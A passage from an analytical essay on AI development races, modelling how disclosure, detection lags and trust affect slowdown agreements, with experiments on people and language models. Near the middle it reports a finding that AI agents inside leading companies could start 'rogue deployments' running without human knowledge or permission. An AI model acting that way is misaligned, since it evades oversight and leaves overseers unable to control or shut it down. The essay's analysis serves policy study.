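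With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 20%, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 40%. If the top two teams are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions.

The overall risk is the average of the winner's risk over all the gaps that could occur. When µ is at least as large as *E*, it is

1 − µ/(*E*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *E*)^(*n* + 1)/(*E*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*)

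With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 for two teams, or about 42%. For five teams it is 1 − 1/3 + 1/192, or about 67%. The other two cases have formulas of their own, and the results are:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

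### Why knowing more can be worse

A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, but it can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, teams have more reason to cut corners if the race is close, which requires only two teams of similar strength. As µ grows, weak winners become rare much faster than close races do. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% if capabilities are public.

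For the same reason, extra teams can make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 1, where most teams are weak, adding the same three teams raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

Armstrong and colleagues say without qualification in their abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more, but their formulas include an exception, which they acknowledge in the text. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if capabilities are public. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than in the other two cases. But a laboratory can hardly avoid learning about its own work, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities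 private and making them public.

### When luck also decides the winner

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each unit of difference in score multiplies the leader's odds of winning by *e*^*m*, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, both states are equally likely to win whatever their scores, and as *m* grows, the race approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

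In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer below 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance.

The switch happens because luck helps most in close races. When two states know they are level, the model gives each a safety of 2/(*mE*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, that is 22% when *m* is 10, 37% when it is 6 and 74% when it is 3. States that know only their own capability respond less when decisiveness falls. Public information also lets a state that is far behind see that it has little to gain from taking risks. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the danger is greater in every case, because each state benefits less from its own caution.

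Gan's formula for the commercial prize has the same form but uses months instead of scores. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.08, so if a lab saved a year by dropping every precaution, the decisiveness would be only 0.9. The lab would have to save 80 months for the decisiveness to reach 6. If Gan's fitted value is roughly right, publishing capabilities shouldn't make the commercial race more dangerous. A military race could be far more decisive, and so could a race in which the first to finish uses its AI to pull further ahead.

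Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take and was spending heavily in secret. Disclosures that are harmless early in a race may therefore be dangerous near the end.

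Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the buildup might not have happened if Soviet leaders had proved their claims, which they couldn't do because the claims were false. Honest figures might also have calmed the United States, by showing that it wasn't behind.

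After Sputnik launched that October, the United States gave its delayed satellite program priority and launched a satellite less than four months later, as one would expect after news of a close race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. Khrushchev's boast does show, however, that parties can lie about their capabilities, a possibility the model leaves out.

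### Rivals who work in secret

Secrecy also affects how soon a race ends. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that each improve an invention in secret and decide when to patent it. The first to patent ends the race and gets the larger reward.

Improvements arrive at random, so a rival that has been silent for longer has probably made more progress. If they come once a year on average, the chance that a rival has made none is 37% after one year and 5% after three. This is a simplification, because a rival with a very good invention would already have patented it. As time passes, each firm becomes more afraid of being beaten and more willing to patent a less valuable invention.

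The race ends sooner on average when progress is public than when it is secret. A firm that can see its rival approaching the point of patenting will patent first. The rival expects this and moves earlier still, and so on until both are willing to stop with very little. Secrecy slows this process because neither firm knows how close the other is. Even with secrecy, both stop sooner than they would if they shared the rewards, at least when what one firm patents doesn't affect what the other earns.

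In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's *Potential competition in preemption games* (2012), a player doesn't even know whether it has a rival until the rival moves. Private information again tends to reduce wasteful competition, but competitive pressure doesn't rise steadily over time as it does for Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms.

Neither model includes the possibility of a disaster. But if patenting stands for releasing an AI system, a longer race leaves more time for testing, which is another reason to be careful about publishing capabilities when rivals are close.

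### Knowing capability and knowing conduct

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* extends its model to a case where each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret during that time and build up a lead before its rival responds. Over a middle range of hazards, pacing is therefore stable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded outside evaluator such as METR, an organization that tests AI models.

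This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because their teams lack different information from Fudenberg and Koh's firms. The teams don't know how strong their rivals are, and they all choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know that they start level but not whether their rival has sped up since.

Adding a promise to the earlier model shows the difference. Suppose two teams are equally capable, both know it, and enmity is 1. Without the promise, neither takes any precautions, so disaster is certain and both get 0. If both promise full safety and keep the promise, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. But a team that secretly cuts its safety to 99% is certain to win and gets 0.99 on average, so the teams won't keep the promise.

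If each team can see the other's safety level and match any cut before the race ends, neither gains from a cut. When one team cuts its safety to 99% and the other matches it, each gets half of 0.99, which is less than the 0.5 each gets at full safety. The promise of full safety is therefore stable, and the risk falls from 100% to zero. The teams already knew each other's capabilities, so the risk falls because they can now see each other's conduct and respond to it in time.

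Knowing each other's capabilities isn't enough to make such a promise stable, even if the teams are unequal. A follower that keeps the promise gets 1 − *E*, and one that secretly cuts its safety just enough to win gets about 1 − Δ, so it breaks the promise whenever the capability gap Δ is smaller than the enmity *E*. If the gap is larger, the leader takes full precautions without a promise.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role when agreements are possible. But knowing what a rival is doing doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster news can tempt each to delay stopping until it sees the other stop.

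### What different disclosures reveal

| Disclosure | What it shows about capability | What it shows about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released models | How close the released models are | Little until the results of a breach reach the market |
| Records of computing power | A rough idea of what a party could build | Whether it has moved computing power into capability research |
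| Tests of internal models | The actual gap | Whether capabilities are rising faster than the agreement allows |
| Safety findings | Sometimes, what a system can do | Whether safety work is continuing, but not how fast capabilities are advancing |

Tracking a party's capability scores over time shows how fast it is progressing as well as where it stands. These scores are imperfect evidence of a breach, since a party may make a lucky discovery or copy a rival while keeping to the agreed level of effort. Records of computing power measure effort more directly, but only if they separate capability research from safety research and from serving customers. Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that outsiders usually know how much a firm invests in research, what facilities it has and who works there, while the results stay secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell much from the size of a data center about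 whether its owner is keeping an agreement.

Safety findings can help by making precautions easier to take, or by persuading an optimistic party that the hazard is higher than it thought. They can also reveal capabilities, because rivals who read that an AI system broke into a company's network learn that it can do so. Publishing capability findings, as all the labs do in Gan's case of complete openness, gives rivals the discovery itself, whereas a benchmark score only reveals a lead without removing it.

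Disclosures that reveal both capability and conduct create a problem familiar from arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements to limit arms are rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. A War on the Rocks article applies their argument to AI. In a close race, disclosure has the further drawback of showing rivals how close they are.

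An evaluator could reduce both drawbacks by examining everything and telling rivals only whether a party had kept within the agreed limit, though the rivals would have to trust the evaluator. How much they learn also depends on the wording of the limit. A finding that a party is below a certain capability level gives rivals an upper bound on its capabilities, while they learn much less from a finding that it used no more than its share of computing power for research.

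### Wide leads and close races

An assessor judging whether a lead is safe to reveal should compare it with the time a follower could gain by dropping precautions. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If dropping every precaution would save the follower 12 months, the gap in Armstrong and colleagues' model is one third, and the leader's safety is 33% at an enmity of 1 and 67% at an enmity of 0.5. If it would save only three months, the follower can't catch up that way, and the leader can take full precautions at any enmity.

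The follower can also save time by breaking a slowdown agreement. If the remaining work would take two years at the agreed speed and one year at full speed, a breach saves a year even if the follower keeps all its other precautions. The agreement may therefore turn a wide lead into a narrow one.

A wide lead is also less reassuring when the rivals are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that a laggard will wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier paper by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The size of the gap also affects which agreements are possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in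 which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only for some gap sizes.

The effect of a disclosure depends on what the parties believed before it. A party that has overestimated its rivals, as the United States did in 1957, may slow down when it learns the truth. Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But a disclosure may also lead a party to speed up, if it had thought a rival was too far ahead to catch and learns that it isn't.

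The leading AI companies can already see from released models that they are close in capability, so publishing more scores for those models would probably change little. They know much less about one another's internal models. Tests of those models could show that a company had kept its word, but they could also show that it was only weeks ahead. An evaluator should report whether the company kept its word, but keep the size of its lead confidential unless the lead is wide.

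## Test whether a breach would be seen and answered in time

An evaluator's finding deters a breach only if it reaches the other parties in time for them to respond. In the repeated game described earlier, a rival notices a breach within a year. How much longer detection could take and still deter a breach depends on how much the violator gains before the others respond, and how much a late response would still hurt it.

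### How late a response can come

Suppose each party paces until it learns of a breach and then races forever. In each period, a party earns *R* (reward) when all parties pace, *T* (temptation) when it races while the others still pace, and *P* (punishment) when all parties race. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P*.

With *d* again the weight a party gives to a payoff one period later, keeping the agreement forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). A breach that goes unanswered for *k* periods earns *T* in each of them and *P* from then on, for a total of

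[*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *Pd*^*k*]/(1 − *d*)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The numerator is what the party gains per period while nobody responds, and the denominator is how much its payoff drops once the others respond.

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the fraction is one half. For a party whose *d* is 0.9 a quarter, the longest tolerable lag is six quarters, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, which is below one half. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 to that party, while a breach is worth 28.7 if the response comes after six quarters and 30.9 if it comes after seven.

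The longest lag depends heavily on how patient the parties are. It is six quarters at a *d* of 0.9, but three at 0.8 and thirteen at 0.95. A party that expects the race to end soon also has less to fear from a late response. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that the race ends for some unrelated reason, after which nobody's earlier conduct matters, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the longest lag falls from six quarters to three. Amodei's forecast at Davos of one or two years would have left only four to eight quarters in total.

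The lag *k* also includes the time a rival takes to respond. A rival that learns of a breach today may need months to move its computing power back into capability research, and the party that committed the breach keeps benefiting until that research produces results.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the same condition for firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market until they can change their own prices. For two firms, *d*^*k* must again be at least one half. With *n* firms, each gets only 1/*n* of the profits from cooperating, so the requirement rises to 1 − 1/*n*. At a *d* of 0.9, cooperation can hold with a response lag of up to three periods for three firms and two periods for four.

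They also find that cooperation is hardest to sustain when demand is temporarily high, because cheating then earns more than usual and the punishment comes later, when demand is closer to normal. A slowdown agreement likewise has to survive the quarter in which a breach is most tempting. In the example with a six-quarter lag, if a new training method would let a lab earn 8 instead of 5 in the first quarter of a breach, the lab could expect 31.7 from breaking the agreement, compared with 30 from keeping it.

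### Telling a breach from bad luck

The condition assumes that nobody ever mistakes innocent conduct for a breach. Stigler (1964) argued that policing a collusive agreement is a problem in the theory of information. In a later model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, each of two firms sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival has undercut it or demand has collapsed. If it always assumed that demand had collapsed, its rival could cheat and blame the market. So both firms have to fight a price war whenever demand collapses, even when neither has cheated, and the war has to last long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

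If *d* is 0.9 and the chance of a collapse in each period is 10%, price wars must last two periods, which reduces the value of cooperation by about 15%. If the chance is 40%, they must last eight periods, which reduces it by two thirds. Above about 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

A lucky discovery can look like a breach in the same way, and false alarms probably do more harm in an AI race than in a cartel. Firms can return to the old price after a price war, but a few months of racing permanently advance the frontier.

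Waiting for better information before responding can help. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) proved that players who learn of each other's moves late can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), the players do this by waiting long enough before they respond. But the wait adds to *k*, so this works only if the parties are patient.

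### When a breach can win the race

All of this assumes that the others can still punish a breach when they discover it. If the party that breached has already won the race, they can't, and that party then receives the winner's payoff instead of *P*.

Suppose the winner gets 5 a quarter for good, and a breach has some chance of winning before anyone responds. If it hasn't won by then, everyone races and gets 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the longest tolerable lag depends on that chance:

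| Chance that the breach wins before a response | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0% | Six quarters |
| 10% | Five quarters |
| 25% | Three quarters |
| 40% | One quarter |
| 50% or more | None |

At 50%, the party that broke the agreement can expect 3 a quarter after the response, the same as it would have had by pacing. It therefore loses nothing in the long run and keeps what it gained before the response. At 75%, it can expect 4 a quarter, so a party that gives more weight to the future has more reason to break the agreement, although patience normally supports one.

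Ivaldi and colleagues similarly argue that, in innovative markets, a firm that expects to make a drastic innovation has less to gain from future cooperation and less to fear from its rivals' retaliation.

The longer a lab's breach goes undetected, the higher its chance of winning, but how fast that chance rises is uncertain. In Gan's formula for the commercial prize, a lab that secretly gained six months on a single, evenly matched rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 61%. The rival could still catch up. It might not be able to if the lab's AI was by then doing most of the work of building its successor, so a detection lag that is tolerable today could later be too long.

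### Models that rivals can't see

A hidden lead weakens the threat even if it doesn't win the race. This happens in the version of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* where firms can race in secret until they deploy. Profits and danger also begin only at deployment, which comes after a lag *L*.

The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives. In the earlier worked case, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is ½ and the hazard is a constant 0.9.

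When a firm that has been racing in secret deploys its first faster model, the rival starts to race too. But the rival's faster models take another *L* to appear. Until then, the value of the first firm's future profits shrinks at a rate of 3 for discounting, plus 0.9 for the hazard, plus 0.5 for its rival's progress, minus 2 for its own, or 2.4 in all. Once the rival's faster models arrive, that rate rises to 2.9. Per unit of current profit, the breach is therefore worth

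(1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

Breaching is worth 0.345 if the rival responds with no lag, the same as an open race, and 0.417 if the rival never responds. Pacing is worth 0.40. Breaching and pacing are worth the same when *e*^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, which corresponds to a lag *L* of about 0.61.

At that lag, the firm gains a lead of 0.30 before its rival can respond. The rival can't go faster than full speed, so the firm keeps its lead permanently and earns about 36% more than it would in a level race.

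The same calculation at other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |

Pacing fails however short the lag is when the danger firms perceive is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, and it survives any lag when that danger is 1 or higher. Between these values, firms that see only moderate danger must learn of a breach much sooner for pacing to survive than firms that see almost enough danger to slow down alone.

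These lags are hard to convert into months. If one unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.9 is close to the rate implied by Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, and a lag of 0.61 is about seven months. But the firms would then discount their profits at 300% a year, which no company does. At 110%, close to the lowest rate the model allows with these profits, the longest tolerable lag is 2.2 years. The calculation is better evidence of how the tolerable lag varies with the hazard than of its length.

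This result also depends on hidden models being harmless. If they were as dangerous as deployed ones, a firm racing in secret would face the danger at once but profit only later. With the numbers in the worked case, the breach would then be worth less than 0.345 at any lag, so secrecy would no longer make it attractive. Hidden models seem to be less dangerous than deployed ones, but not harmless. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside four leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months.

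### How long companies keep models to themselves

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could. Six months is well within the six quarters of the repeated game, but a company that changes speed takes more than six months to release a model that reflects the change, because it first has to train the model.

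Labs may never release some models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought labs would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Rivals would then see only a weaker copy. Others pointed out that labs need revenue, that insiders leak and that companies like to boast, all of which would shorten the time before rivals learned of a model.

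A lab could breach a slowdown by handing more of its research to a model that it has already released and the public has tested. The model's benchmark scores would stay the same, so they wouldn't reveal the breach. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know how much autonomy a lab gives its models internally and how far it has automated its research, whether or not the public can use the same models.

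The law does little to shorten the lag. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that rules often leave the line between exempt research and regulated deployment unclear, so a company can run a system internally without triggering any obligations.

METR's exercise comes closer to what a slowdown agreement would need. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about trends in their pace of progress. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically rather than wait for a release. The first assessment window closed on March 16, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October. A breach that began on March 17 would therefore have gone unexamined for at least four and a half months.

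A longer gap was possible, because the companies could leave the pilot at any point without METR disclosing it. They could also redact private information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it thought they mattered to its conclusions. Those terms helped get a voluntary pilot started, but under the same terms a company that had broken a slowdown agreement could drop out without the others being told. For the agreement to work, the other companies would have to learn at once that an evaluator had lost access, and treat that as a possible breach.

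### Learning that a rival has stopped

So far, firms have needed to learn that a rival has sped up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite case, in which both firms are already racing and each has to learn that the other has stopped. Stopping is permanent, and a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, which averages half a unit of time if the detection rate is 2. Until then, it can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

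In the example, the discount rate *r* is 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *a* of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *b* of 0.25, and the hazard is 1 while either firm continues. A joint stop is worth 10 times current profit, and racing forever is worth about 1.18 times current profit.

A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival finds out and stops too. If the rival never does, stopping is worth only 0.74. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the detection rate is above

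*ra*/(hazard − *a* + *b*)

which is 1/15 in the example. Below that rate, racing forever sustains itself, because neither firm gains by stopping alone. (Both could still stop in another equilibrium.) Above it, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium.

This threshold is very low. At a rate of 1/15, the rival has only about a 6% chance of learning of the stop before a disaster. The firm still takes that chance because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race. A higher hazard lowers the threshold further, to 1/35 if the hazard is 2.

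Clearing the bar doesn't make the firms stop at once. Each would rather stop second, since it could keep improving its technology until it heard that the other had stopped. With fast detection, stopping second is worth roughly 0.75/(0.1 × the detection rate) more than stopping first, or 0.75 at a rate of 10. Each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while the joint stop is delayed. At that rate of detection, a firm would therefore lose more than it could gain by holding out for longer than about 0.1 units of time, which is the average time the news takes to arrive, and faster news would shorten the standoff.

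### How much trust a stop requires

These results assume that each firm knows its rival would stop after seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, which they call "crazy". A rational firm could also keep going after its rival had stopped, and in this example it would if it thought the hazard was below 0.5.

Trust here means the odds that a rival is willing to stop. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a chance of about 8%. At a detection rate of 0.5, the model has three zones:

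| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Always race forever |
| About 9% to 17% | Stop together at once, or race forever |
| Above about 17% | May stop together at once; less likely to race forever as trust rises |

In the low zone, the chance that the rival will also stop is too small to justify the risk of stopping alone. In the middle zone, a willing firm will stop on an agreed date if it expects a willing rival to do the same, but it won't stop first. In the high zone, it would stop first if it thought its rival probably wouldn't.

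The paper's guarantee is very weak just inside the high zone. The chance that two willing firms both race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the boundary odds to the actual odds. This limit is almost 100% near the boundary and about 18% when each firm thinks the other has a one-in-three chance of being willing.

### Why faster detection can break a joint stop

A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can secretly keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. That way, it stops a little late if the rival is willing to stop and avoids falling behind if the rival isn't. Continuing to race prolongs the danger, but the sooner a firm can detect that its rival has stopped, the shorter the wait and the less danger it adds. Faster detection also makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner.

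With odds of 0.09, the four options are worth:

| Detection rate | Stop on the agreed date | Wait to see the rival stop on that date | Stop first while the rival waits | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two columns assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date. At a rate of 0.3, a firm that expects this does best to stop on that date too. At a rate of 1, both firms would rather wait and see, so neither stops. Stopping first is worse than racing, so both race until a disaster happens. At a rate of 2, stopping first is slightly better than racing, so the firms won't necessarily race forever.

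The joint stop fails when the detection rate passes 0.43, but a first move becomes worthwhile only at 1.79. At this level of trust, an inspection scheme that cut the average detection delay from 3 units of time to 1 would therefore do harm. The delay would have to fall below about 0.56 before inspections helped again. Even then the improvement could be small, because at a rate of 2 the paper's guarantee still allows a 90% chance that two willing firms race forever.

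In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summed up the paper as "trust, but verify" and compared it to nuclear arms control. The phrase fairly describes what the firms need overall, but insisting on verification before stopping also makes the joint stop fail.

How often this would happen depends on the hazard and on how much the firms trust each other. In the example, where the hazard is 1, faster detection destroys a joint stop before it makes going first worthwhile only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing between about 7% and 12%. With more trust than that, going first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop fails. If the hazard is 0.6, the range moves to between about 34% and 42%, because racing is less dangerous and a firm needs more trust to give it up. Rivals who are unsure of each other could easily fall in that range.

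A firm needs some trust in its rival to stop first, however good the monitoring is, because inspectors can report what the rival has done but not what it would do next. With instant detection and a hazard of 1, the firm won't stop first unless it sees at least a 4.7% chance that its rival is willing to stop too. At a hazard of 0.6, it needs to see about a 13% chance.

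## Check the models against experiments and past agreements

The models so far assume that firms work out one another's best replies and act on them. The people running the companies and governments that would have to keep a slowdown agreement may not do this. Researchers have tested some of the models by having people race for small sums of money. Price-fixing cartels and past restraints on technology show how agreements to hold back turn out when much more is at stake.

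### A race among players who copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact calculation with imitation. In the model, 100 players meet in pairs and race for a large prize. A player can develop safely, or ignore safety and go *s* times as fast. Some players start safe and then copy their rival's last move. A player who ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability *p*. Players tend to copy the strategies of others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategies at random.

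Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is worth far more than anything a player earns along the way. If two safe players earn an average of 1 each per round, the other payoffs are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3(1 − *p*) | 1.5(1 − *p*) |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once *p* exceeds 33%. But imitation favors safety only above 78%, where a safe player does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone. By the test used earlier, the game in this zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67% and a stag hunt above that. In the stag hunt, a player still needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will be safe for safety to be the better choice.

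These cutoffs apply when the prize is close. If it is far enough away, earnings along the way matter more than winning, and safe players dominate at a risk of 60%, where unsafe players would dominate if the prize were close.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe play also becomes less common when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. If all players have the same number of rivals, it hardly matters who competes with whom. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, so this effect probably wouldn't make unsafe play much less common among them.

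### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this game on people. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

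Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players made different choices, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

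Suppose each player commits to one choice for the whole race, and let *p* be the maximum risk. The expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Playing safe is the best reply to a safe rival when *p* is above about 51.5%. Playing unsafe is the best reply to an unsafe rival when *p* is below about 92.1%. Below about 13%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. The 10% group therefore faced a deadlock, and the other two groups faced stag hunts.

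In the stag hunt with a maximum risk of 60%, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too, while in the one with a maximum risk of 90%, 3% confidence is enough. Yet participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% and preregistered that prediction.

The 10% group made unsafe choices 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

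The calculation also assumes that players never vary their choices. A player who plays unsafe once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins. Even in the 90% group, this player's chance of a setback is only 10%, so they can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Gan's labs break a common rule for much the same reason.

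Players who copy their rival's last move can make safety stable at 90%. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the prize and keeps its other earnings without risk. According to Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the imitation model with these strategies predicts this pattern:

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed unsafe choices |
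|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that payoffs hardly affect whom players copy. But when copying is that random, we learn little about incentives from the model.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of participants' choices was what their rival had just done. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. These results support the assumption in the repeated-game models that parties respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves. They also suggest that a mistaken report of a breach could start a race.

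The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant, and isn't significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. The effect also reverses after a round in which the player chose unsafe development and the rival didn't. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed.

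The experiment's rules would encourage this pattern anyway. Only winners can suffer a setback, so an unsafe choice can't hurt a player who is behind unless they catch up. In most of the models discussed earlier, a disaster harms every party, including those behind. A careful party in those models can still suffer from a rival's carelessness, whereas a participant in this experiment could avoid all risk by playing safe.

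Han and colleagues found that their cutoffs for a close prize don't change if a setback also harms the other player. But in their model the loser of such a race has almost nothing that a setback could harm, while an AI company that comes second may still have a large business.

The participants also could not talk or make promises, so the experiment shows how people race without an agreement but does not test whether they would keep one.

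### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the game to seven language models and compared the first five rounds of play. Each model played 60 times.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it responded to risk far more than people did. People also varied more, showing all eleven patterns of play that the researchers sorted the games into, while the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two.

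These results can't show how often firms would race. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt to describe the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different, smaller model. That model recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

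The study shows that different decision-makers can behave very differently under the same payoffs. That is a reason to look at who makes a firm's decisions as well as at its incentives. The results would matter more directly if companies let such models decide how to divide computing power between safety and capabilities.

In a smaller trial with more players, the unsafe rate for GPT-5-nano was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rate didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so the trial is a poor test of the models of competition.

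### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

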